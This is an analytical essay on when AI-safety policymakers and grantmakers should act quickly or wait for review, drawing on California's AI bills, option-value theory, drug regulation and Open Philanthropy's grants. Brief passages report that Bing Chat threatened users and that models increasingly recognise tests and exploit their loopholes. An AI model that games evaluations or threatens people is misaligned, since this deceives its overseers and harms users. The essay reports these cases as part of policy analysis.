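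People disagree about whether acting too early or waiting too long is the more likely mistake. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep to existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of earlier computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of the chance of catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to check them against.

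Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these and reply that the demand favours inaction. They argue that companies control evidence about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system can run without trouble until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years arguing that more research was needed before they were regulated, and Casper and colleagues compare their language with similar recent statements about AI.

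The history shows that an industry can use calls for evidence to stall. But Casper and colleagues collect only cases in which the danger turned out to be real, so we can't tell from them how often such calls are wrong. To decide whether to wait, we also need to know how many scares came to nothing.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by forbidding them to release certain models, while process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents or publish risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence and waste only some paperwork if they turn out to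 be pointless. Process rules also leave the decision about substantive rules open, and decision theorists call the value of doing so option value.

Casper and colleagues call the paperwork negligible beside the long list of risks from AI, but it would be fairer to compare it with how much the rule would reduce those risks. A register of large models has value only if a regulator might act differently after reading it. That condition is easy to meet because governments know so little about what happens inside AI companies.

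Waiting may not bring better evidence unless someone gathers it. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that postpones a decision by a year, hoping for clearer test results, could end up with less informative ones.

### A year of review in California

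California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, had experts study the subject, and signed a different bill exactly one year later. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. According to Bustamante, the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, Wiener amended it heavily in August after advice from industry, and the new version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and then the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

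Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and announced with the veto that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to produce such an analysis (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024).

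The working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June, eight and a half months after the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill, but recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The two camps may disagree less than their slogans suggest, since these are mostly process rules and Bommasani and Li had both signed the 2024 article asking for a high standard of evidence.

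Wiener's second bill, SB 53, set out to put the recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Two analyses by committee staff, one from July by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and one from September by the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), show how much the law had changed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
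|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers must adopt one before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | No ban |
| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Reports go to the existing emergency services office |

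Not all of this was due to the review. In July the committee added yearly audits from 2030 because the working group had recommended third-party assessment. By September legislators had removed them to meet opponents' concerns, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 also keeps the feature Newsom had criticised most, a threshold based on training computation. It applies only to developers of models above that threshold, and its main duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

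The final text itself got very little review. The last amendments appeared less than a week before the committee's 11 September hearing, and committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

The year did bring wider agreement. An earlier version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37–0, and Anthropic, one of the developers it would regulate, supported the September version. In the California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the working group's leaders gave measured approval, saying the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to a bill that Newsom had vetoed "amidst industry opposition". On that reading, the agreement owed as much to weaker rules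 as to better evidence.

It is harder to establish what was lost by waiting a year. A California bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025, and most of SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the state had neither law during 2025. According to Cotra, time horizons were then doubling a little less than twice a year, so the tasks that models could complete nearly quadrupled in length. Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even between their March draft and their June report.

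No catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 aimed to prevent happened in 2025, and companies voluntarily did some of what it would have required. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year. Several also released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The more lasting loss may be the bill's audits and its ban on dangerous releases, which were never adopted. Someone who agrees with Newsom that the bill risked creating a false sense of security will count their absence as a gain.

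### What medicine has measured

Drug regulators face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, but with far better data. Under the usual American standard, a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck, whether the disease is mild or kills nearly everyone who has it.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the approval threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients. They weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of withholding one that works, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and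 1.5%, so the usual threshold was too lenient.

A looser threshold also saves time. By the standard formula for sample size, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works needs a number of patients proportional to (z + 1.28)², where z is 1.96 for a threshold of 2.5% and 0.67 for a threshold of 25%. The trial with the 25% threshold needs only a little over a third as many patients, and researchers can usually recruit them sooner.

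These results support varying the amount of review with the harm that doing nothing would cause, but they are a weaker guide to how much to vary it for AI. Isakov and colleagues could look up how many people each disease kills, whereas people who study AI disagree about the chance of catastrophe by a factor of hundreds. A bad AI law also affects people who would otherwise have been fine, while an ineffective drug for a fatal disease mainly harms patients who were already dying.

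Delay can lead to deaths even before a trial begins, while researchers wait for an ethics board to approve it. *A Method to Estimate the Cost in Lives of Ethics Board Review of Biomedical Research* (Whitney and Schneider, 2011) proposes a way to estimate how many. The main step in such an estimate is to multiply the number of lives a treatment would save each year by the length of the delay in years. If a treatment will save 12,000 lives a year once doctors adopt it, and review delays the research by three months, the delay leads to 3,000 deaths.

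That figure is invented, and it holds only if delaying a study by three months delays the treatment by three months, and only for research that succeeds. If one delayed study in ten leads to such a treatment, an average of 300 lives are lost per delayed study. A full estimate would also subtract the deaths and injuries that ethics boards prevent, which are much harder to count because they never happen.

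The same correction applies to the deception tool. At a closing rate of 10% a month, a month's delay loses 9.5 points if the tool turns out to be good, and the researcher who built it will naturally think of the loss that way. The average loss across everything the better reviewer might find is 4.5 points.

### Telling a real deadline from a felt one

The analysis so far depends on the closing rate, and the officer will most likely get that estimate from an applicant who wants the money. The officer should therefore ask what event will close the window, who controls it, and what will be impossible the day after. An applicant could answer all three questions by saying that the legislative session ends on Friday, but not by saying that AI is moving fast, though that may be true.

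A deadline with a known date also works differently from a steady closing rate. Suppose a developer will choose its safety tests in six months, and the researcher needs three months to build the tool. A two-month review then loses nothing, but a four-month review makes the tool useless. The officer can count back from the deadline to see how long a review can take, and often she will find there is time for one. She can also ask whoever set the deadline for an extension.

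Where no closing date exists, the fund may be able to estimate the closing rate from its own records. It could take ten past proposals that applicants had called urgent and count how many had become impossible six months later. At a closing rate of 10% a month, about 45% of them would have. If only one had, the implied rate would be 1.8% a month, and acting at once would be preferable only if the better review took more than three years. Ten cases is a very small sample, though, and one closure in ten only just rules out a true rate of 10%.

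Many claims of urgency in AI safety rest on AI speeding up AI research. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems). According to this summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz concludes that "we are running out of time."

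If the tool's window closes because AI advances, and 10% a month was right at the old pace, the new rate would be 20% a month, with a range from 13% to 30%. The officer's limit would fall from 6.3 months to about 3.2, with a range from 2.1 to 4.9. A review of a few weeks would still be worthwhile anywhere in that range.

Outsiders can't fully check the claim. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

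People who expect powerful AI to arrive soon disagree about how much vetting interventions need. Some say funders should lower their standards and worry less about downsides, because the default outcome is bad and there may be only a few months left to change it. Others answer that an ill-informed campaign for vague or unworkable demands could provoke opposition just when a better proposal needs support, with no time left to recover.

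The disagreement is largely about how much harm a failure would do. If things are going badly anyway, a harmful tool makes little difference. If a failure loses 50 points instead of 150, funding at once is worth 55, and the better review is worth nothing because the officer should fund the tool even if the reviewer flags it. But if a failure would ruin the last good chance, it might lose 250 points. Funding at once is then worth −5, the review raises her expected value to 41, and she should wait for it even if the window will probably shut. So even on a short timeline, she needs to judge which of these descriptions fits the plan before deciding whether to skip review.

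### Slowing AI down to gain time for review

The officer can only adapt to the closing rate, but governments and AI companies may be able to lower it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

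If one such wait fell during the tool's review and paused the closing of its window, the officer's limit would rise from 6.3 months to between 8.3 and 9.3, long enough for even an eight-month review. A rule that permanently halved the closing rate would double the limit to 12.6 months. Findings would also stay useful for longer. If the time horizon doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, the reviewer whose advantage halves with each doubling would remain worth listening to for 10.6 months.

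Pacing AI development would give reviewers more time only when a window closes because AI advances. It wouldn't postpone the end of a legislative session or keep a researcher from accepting another job. The extra time is also worth little unless reviewers use it, and to do that under Amodei's plan, they would need access to the new model during the wait.

A pacing law could also backfire, so it needs review too, and capabilities would keep growing at their present speed during that review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes a draft in the US Congress called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By then, at METR's current doubling time, models could complete tasks 32 times as long as they can now.

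## Irreversible actions and small first steps

A legislature can repeal a law that slows AI development, but nobody can recall a published tool once other people have copied it. This affects how much review each deserves, because review prevents mistakes, and a mistake is less worth preventing if it is easy to correct.

Economists worked out the theory while thinking about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys an environment of uncertain value, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. A planner who waits may find out what the land is worth and can still build on it afterwards, but one who builds now loses that choice. So building now has to make up for the lost chance to learn first, as well as for the lost land. The option value is the worth of that chance.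 (Environmental economists often say "quasi-option value", because they had already used the shorter name for something else.)

### The two-period argument

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short version with two periods. The planner can build now, or wait and decide in the second period. B₁(1) is the first-period benefit if she builds now and B₁(0) is the benefit if she doesn't. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the second-period benefits with and without the building, where θ is whatever she doesn't yet know. She learns θ at the start of the second period. Her two choices are worth

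build now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

wait: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Only the second line contains a maximum, because a planner who has already built has nothing left to choose. If she forgot that she was going to learn θ, she would value waiting at only B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. The option value is the amount she would leave out:

option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

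This is again the expected value of perfect information, applied to the second-period choice, and only someone who hasn't yet built can gain it. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" left it out.

The deception tool shows how much difference this can make. Suppose its effects would be spread evenly over two years, nobody could withdraw it, and the officer will learn after the first year whether it is harmful, whether or not she funds it now. Funding it now is worth 25 points. If she waits a year, she will fund it only if it is good and will get half the benefit, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 points. An officer who ignored what she would learn would value waiting at 12.5 points, half of 25, and would fund the tool immediately. The option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 22.5 points, and including it makes waiting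 the better choice.

An irreversible action isn't always worth delaying. If two thirds of the tool's effects came in the first year, waiting would be worth only about 23 points and the officer should go ahead. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". They also agree with a critic that option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not an input to it. An officer who has already counted what she would learn by waiting therefore shouldn't subtract a further penalty because the plan is irreversible.

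Estimates of the option value vary a lot. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a study of Costa Rican forests found that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the amount they wanted for giving up the chance to learn first was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay. Nobody seems to have made such an estimate for an AI safety intervention. If the officer won't learn anything by waiting, the option value is zero, however irreversible the plan is.

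### Harm that someone can undo

Now suppose the officer can withdraw the tool after the first year if it proves harmful. A bad tool then loses 75 points instead of 150, and funding it at once is worth 70 − 22.5 = 47.5 points. Waiting a year is worth only 35 points, so she should fund the tool now and watch it closely.

She also has much less need of a reviewer. With the one who is right 80% of the time, her expected value is

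0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 75 = 51.5,

so the review is worth 4 points instead of 22. The reviewer's flags now save only 18 points by stopping harmful tools, and they still lose 14 by stopping good ones. If she could undo more than about 61% of the harm, she should fund the tool even after a flag, and the review would be worth nothing.

All this assumes that someone notices the harm and is able and willing to act. If the officer would withdraw a harmful tool only half the time, the average loss is 112.5 points and the review is worth 13 points.

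A small grant is among the easiest interventions to reverse. The fund can't get back the salary it has paid or undo what the grantee has published, but it can decline to renew. It can also build in a stopping point by making the second half of the grant conditional on milestones, an option Hazell (2026) mentions in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*.

A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This limits how long a bad law can last, but it also lets opponents end a good law just by preventing a vote. Companies may also put off spending on compliance if they expect the law to lapse, in which case the legislature learns little about the law's effects.

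Publication is at the other extreme. If a paper describes a way to get around a model's safety training, or a developer releases a model's weights, a later retraction removes only the official copy. The officer should use the full −150 for a plan that involves publication. She might be able to have the researcher stop updating the deception tool, but other people could keep using the old version.

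### When waiting is irreversible too

Doing nothing can also have permanent effects. If the officer waits a year and a developer releases a deceptive model that the tool would have caught, she can't go back and fund the tool.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) examines a choice in which both acting and waiting have effects that are hard to reverse. A government can adopt a pollution policy now or decide in ten years, when it will know how harmful the pollution is. The policy costs $2 billion that nobody can recover, but pollution emitted during the wait lingers. With Pindyck's illustrative numbers, waiting is slightly better, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the policy by $0.5 billion. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion, because the government may find it never needs the policy, and allows $1.24 billion of damage that adopting now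 would prevent. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, that damage rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act now.

The government also has more reason to act now if it can reverse the policy later. If it could cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of the cost, adopting now would be better than waiting by about $0.1 billion. By Pindyck's formula, adopting now becomes the better choice when about three quarters of the cost is recoverable. This is the best argument for a sunset clause on a law whose benefits are uncertain, provided that most of the cost stops when the law expires.

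For the officer, the comparison is between what each choice would lose permanently. If waiting will reveal the truth, she should compare

chance the plan is good × benefit lost for ever by waiting

with

chance the plan is harmful × harm from acting now that nobody can undo.

With effects spread evenly over two years, waiting loses 0.7 × 50 = 35 points and acting loses 0.3 × 150 = 45, so she should wait. If she can withdraw the tool after a year, acting loses only 22.5, so she should act. Showing that one option is irreversible doesn't settle the choice, because the other may be irreversible too. Opponents of an AI law may be right that it will be hard to repeal, and its supporters may also be right that nobody can recall a dangerous model.

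Pindyck also finds, counterintuitively, that waiting becomes more attractive when the future damage is more uncertain but its average stays the same. The advantage of waiting rises from $0.09 billion to $0.51 billion. After ten years, the government still adopts the policy if the news is bad, and it has saved the money if the news is good. A wider range of possible damage makes the good news better. This works only because the government can still act usefully after bad news, so it would be a mistake to apply the result to an AI catastrophe that could happen during the wait and leave nobody able to respond.

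Waiting can also become permanent simply because people forget. Heyes and Kapur (2023), in *The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible*, study organisations that postpone a project intending to "look to return to this later, when we know more". By then, newer projects are competing for the same staff. In their model, this gives the organisation a reason to decide earlier than Arrow and Fisher's argument implies, and a stronger one if it expects important projects to arrive later. If the officer's fund returned to only half the proposals it postponed, waiting a year would be worth 17.5 points instead of 35, and she should fund the tool now.

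### Learning from a pilot

In the cases so far, the information arrives whether or not the officer acts. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with "dependent learning", where only acting reveals the truth. For example, a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Here the prospect of learning is a reason to act, and how much to do depends on how large a trial must be to produce useful information.

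Suppose the officer can try the deception tool at one tenth of full scale, perhaps by having a few developers use it while someone checks whether they drop their other tests. The pilot has a tenth of the full effect, so it gains 10 points if the tool is good and loses 15 if it is harmful. Ignore delay for the moment. If the pilot always reveals the truth, she expands a good tool, for 100 points in all, and stops a harmful one after losing 15:

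0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 15 = 65.5.

That is far better than the 47 points from reviewing the tool and then funding it at full scale, and not much worse than the 70 from perfect information. If the pilot reveals the truth only half the time, she expands the tool whenever she learns nothing, and the plan is worth about 45. If the harms appear only at full scale, she learns nothing from the pilot and the value stays at 25. The pilot beats the better reviewer if it reveals the truth more than about 54% of the time.

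She could also get a review before starting the pilot:

| What the pilot reveals | Pilot alone | Review, then pilot | Added by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, always | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |
| The truth, half the time | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Nothing | 25 | 47 | 22 |

In the top row, the review has no value because she should run the pilot even if the reviewer flags the tool. A flagged tool still has a 37% chance of being good, and the pilot risks only 15 points. A fund that puts every small trial through the same review as a full programme is therefore probably reviewing some trials unnecessarily. It would do better to ask the reviewer whether the pilot could show the harm that worries the officer.

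A small first step often can't reveal the harm that a full rollout would cause. If a tool for detecting deception in AI models misses a certain kind of deception, a pilot with known test cases may reveal this within weeks. But a pilot with a few developers under observation won't show whether the whole industry would come to treat a clean result as permission to release a model. A small test can also miss political backlash. A campaign tested on a few hundred people may go well because no opponent has noticed it.

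A pilot like that can even make things worse. Suppose the chance of harm is 50%, so the officer would reject the tool without a pilot. The pilot goes smoothly, as it would whether or not the tool is harmful, but she takes this as proof that the tool is safe and expands it, even though expanding it is worth −25 points.

Pilots also take time. If this one takes six months and the window closes at 10% a month, the fully informative version is worth about 37 points instead of 65.5. Some pilots are also hard to keep small. A tool that one developer has on trial can leak, and a grantee who has hired staff for a trial is hard to turn away. If the officer would expand the tool whatever the pilot showed, the pilot is again worth 25 points.

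### The first MATS grant and the OpenAI grant

Two early decisions by Open Philanthropy show the benefits and limits of committing in stages. One led to MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research by pairing them with mentors. The other was to give OpenAI $30 million.

Hazell, a former grantmaker at the organisation, quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, as saying that MATS received its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019, when it was a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

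The reasons given at the time were more modest. The grant is probably the one described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, which matches the amount, the year and the university. It paid for student research and a speaker series run by two lecturers who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The description doesn't mention MATS or AI. In January 2021 the same lecturers' initiative received $1.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Open Philanthropy later gave $195,000 for MATS itself, which was then a two-month programme, and about $1 million for the second cohort.

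These four commitments come to just under $3 million, a tenth of what OpenAI received. A reviewer in 2019 could not have judged the plan for MATS, because there wasn't one yet. The first grant was a reasonable bet because the funder would have lost little beyond the money if it failed, and could look at the results before giving more.

People who work in grantmaking chose this example because it went well. Manifund, a funding platform, gives a similar example of $143,000 that started the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation and received a $160 million grant. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the value of such a programme. They could if they were large enough to outweigh all the failures, but we would need to know what happened to the other small grants to check that. A small first step also achieves little if nobody follows it up. In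 *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving takes pride in having encouraged grantees to propose bigger plans.

Open Philanthropy made its March 2017 grant to OpenAI to gain influence. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best combined leading research with an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if such AI came within 20 years. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, and expected that working closely with OpenAI would help it react to whatever happened.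 This is an option-value argument for acting early, since a board seat at a young non-profit might not be available later.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, written just after the grant, argued that if OpenAI was mostly not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, its existence would draw attention and money away from groups that were. Later criticism relies more on how things turned out. In May 2026, a reader commenting on lukeprog's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

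Hindsight is a poor way to judge these decisions. An officer who always follows the better reviewer's advice will still fund six harmful tools for every 56 good ones, and each of the six will later look like a blunder. The funder was also right that OpenAI would matter enormously. To show that the grant did harm, a critic would have to show what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI had other large sources of money, so the $30 million is less likely to have sped up AI much, but also less likely to have bought much influence.

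It is fairer to judge the decision by what the funder wrote in 2017. The write-up names possible disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, but it doesn't discuss the chance that the money or the endorsement would speed up a race to build dangerous AI. The funder consulted other organisations as well as its technical advisers, but two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both also shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The funder disclosed these ties, but disclosure doesn't make the advisers' errors independent, and a sceptic with no ties to OpenAI would have been worth asking. The funder also said it would be "prohibitively difficult to communicate our full thinking" on the grant's size, so outsiders can't check whether the odds it had in mind justified the bet.

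This grant was also nominally paid in stages, at $10 million a year with informal yearly reviews. But the write-up includes no provision for stopping the payments after a bad review, and stopping them would not have undone the endorsement. A yearly review was also unlikely to detect the harm critics feared most, because a faster race might take many years to become visible.

Open Philanthropy could have taken a smaller first step. OpenAI originally approached it about money for safety research, and it responded with the $30 million partnership. A research grant would have let the funder see how OpenAI's leaders treated safety work before it put its reputation behind them. But by the time it had seen enough, OpenAI might no longer have needed its money or had a board seat to offer.

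## The cost of reviewers' time

A fund that commits money in stages needs someone to judge the first stage before it pays for the second, and that person usually has other proposals waiting. The opportunity cost of an hour of review is the value of the best other use of that hour, which can be far more than the reviewer's hourly pay.

Suppose a grantmaker earns $180,000 a year and works 1,800 hours, so a 20-hour review costs her fund $2,000 in pay. If she would otherwise have spent those hours approving good grants that nobody else has time to look at, the fund also loses the good those grants would have done. Her pay would be a fair measure of that loss only if the fund could hire another equally good reviewer whenever it wanted one, and AI safety funders report that they can't.

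### How scarce grantmakers are

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. He thought these people had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and would direct more than a billion in 2026. At Coefficient Giving he regularly saw the team reject or delay proposals that plausibly deserved money, mostly because it lacked the staff to evaluate them properly.

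Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, wrote in May that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. Without the extra hire, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

Both men were encouraging people to apply for such jobs. *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports the same shortage, but the main funder of its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is Coefficient Giving. A commenter later mocked the idea of a shortage and posted a rejection email from Muehlhauser's hiring round that reported more than 1,500 applicants. Muehlhauser says that too few applicants meet the standard for the role and that managers' time is scarce too. Reviewers' hours are limited for now, whoever is right about the hiring.

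Dividing $30 million by 1,800 working hours gives about $16,700 of grants per hour. At that rate, a 20-hour review of one proposal delays about $333,000 in other grants.

Counting the whole $333,000 as lost overstates the cost, because someone can give the money away later. The loss is only the difference between the good the money would have done now and the good it does instead. If a dollar granted a year late does 20% less good than a dollar granted today, an hour of review costs 20% of $16,700, or about $3,300. The 20% is a guess. It is lower than the loss from delaying a single project that might not be possible later, because the money can go to a different project next year.

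The true figure could be lower still. A grantmaker can move millions of dollars in an afternoon by renewing a large grant, while finding a founder for a new organisation may take weeks, so an hour lost to a review may be worth much less than the average hour. Some of the delayed projects would also have found money elsewhere. One commenter on Hazell's post put the average at only about $10 million per grantmaker a year, which would lower the value of an hour to $1,100.

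On the other hand, the money will wait longer than a year if nobody has time for it next year. Hazell's impression is that the money available for AI safety is growing quite a bit faster than the number of grantmakers. If the shortage lasts three years and delayed money loses 20% of its value each year, it loses 49% in total, and an hour of a reviewer's time is worth about $8,100. The rest of these calculations use $3,300.

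### How much review a grant deserves

The officer has to put reviewers' hours and the deception tool's points in dollars to compare them. Suppose each point is worth 1% of the grant. A successful $25,000 tool then does $25,000 more good than the money would have done otherwise, and a harmful one does $37,500 of damage. Funding the tool without review gains 25 cents per dollar on average, close to the 20 cents assumed for other grants.

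The reviewer who is right 80% of the time adds 22 points, or 22% of the grant:

| Size of grant | Value of the review | Longest review worth having |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $5,500 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| $300,000 | $66,000 | 20 hours |
| $10 million | $2.2 million | 667 hours |

If a full investigation takes 20 hours and is right 80% of the time, it is worth doing only for grants above $300,000. A fund that valued those hours at the grantmaker's pay would set the threshold at about $9,000. It would then spend 20 hours investigating a $25,000 grant, gaining $5,500 but giving up $66,000 worth of other work.

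The $25,000 grant is worth a short review. If someone can read the proposal in half an hour and judge it correctly 70% of the time, the review is worth about $2,600 and costs $1,650. If it took an hour with the same accuracy, it would cost more than it was worth. An AI check is a sensible first step, as long as the officer doesn't spend an hour reading its output.

For the $10 million grant, a single review would be worth its cost up to 667 hours, but an officer with that much time should ask several people. Suppose each independent reviewer takes 20 hours and she follows the majority. Each additional pair of reviewers then costs $132,000 in time. Going from five reviewers to seven adds about $280,000 of value, going from seven to nine adds $158,000, and going from nine to eleven adds only $91,000, so she should stop at nine reviewers, or 180 hours. Real reviewers share some mistakes, so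 she should probably stop sooner. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, nine of them are equivalent to about three and a half independent ones. She can save more time by asking them one at a time.

The size of a grant is not a very good guide to how much review it needs. A $25,000 grant might pay for a tool that every developer adopts. If success would do $500,000 of good and failure $750,000 of damage, the review is worth $110,000, which justifies 33 hours of work. A $10 million grant may only renew the funding of a well-run organisation. If the chance of harm is only 10%, a verdict from the reviewer who is right 80% of the time can't change the decision, so the review is worth nothing. Before sorting proposals by budget, a fund should spend a few minutes on each one asking how much damage it could do and whether the decision is close.

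A funder can save reviewers' time by rejecting weak proposals early. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever information might make him say no the fastest, so that he can concentrate on the strongest proposals. He will probably turn down some good ones over doubts that a phone call would have settled, but that may be acceptable when the grants are $25,000.

### The dispute over rigour

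Muehlhauser's post started a long argument about whether funders need more grantmakers or just less investigation. Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of an extra $10 million. He said SFF hires temporary grantmakers, who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it does harm.

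Muehlhauser answered that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Its uses for more money may be worthwhile but not as good as Coefficient Giving's other options. It may have found those uses since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving's staff can't check such claims every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He also had information about some of SFF's grantees that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether its grantmakers would have made the same choices with more time.

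Alexander has a strong case where grants are held up only by the queue for review. Suppose Coefficient Giving gave the five organisations $50 million after 100 hours of checks. That is $500,000 per hour, 30 times the average. The hours would be as well spent as usual even if each dollar did less than one cent more good than it would have done next year, instead of 20 cents more. But giving the money now could do less good than waiting if an organisation can't manage faster growth or a much better use for the money turns up later. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

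Marcus Abramovitch, who has made grants through Manifund, doubted that the shortage was real. He assumed about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. At roughly ten people per organisation, each grantmaker would have about three organisations, and many grants are renewals that require little more than checking the plans. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker posting as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to count the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. Some renewals are quick, cb wrote, but in other cases grantmakers help with strategy and hiring. Abramovitch was not convinced, and suggested that if there is plenty of money and too few projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects.

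They disagree partly about what grantmakers are for. Muehlhauser expects his team's new staff to spend most of their time on active grantmaking, which means working out what the field lacks and finding founders to build it. Reviewing incoming proposals less thoroughly would free up only some of the time this takes. Aaron Scher, who joined the discussion in July, thought the case for more grantmakers therefore depended on whether active grantmaking works, and he had not seen evidence that justified confidence in it.

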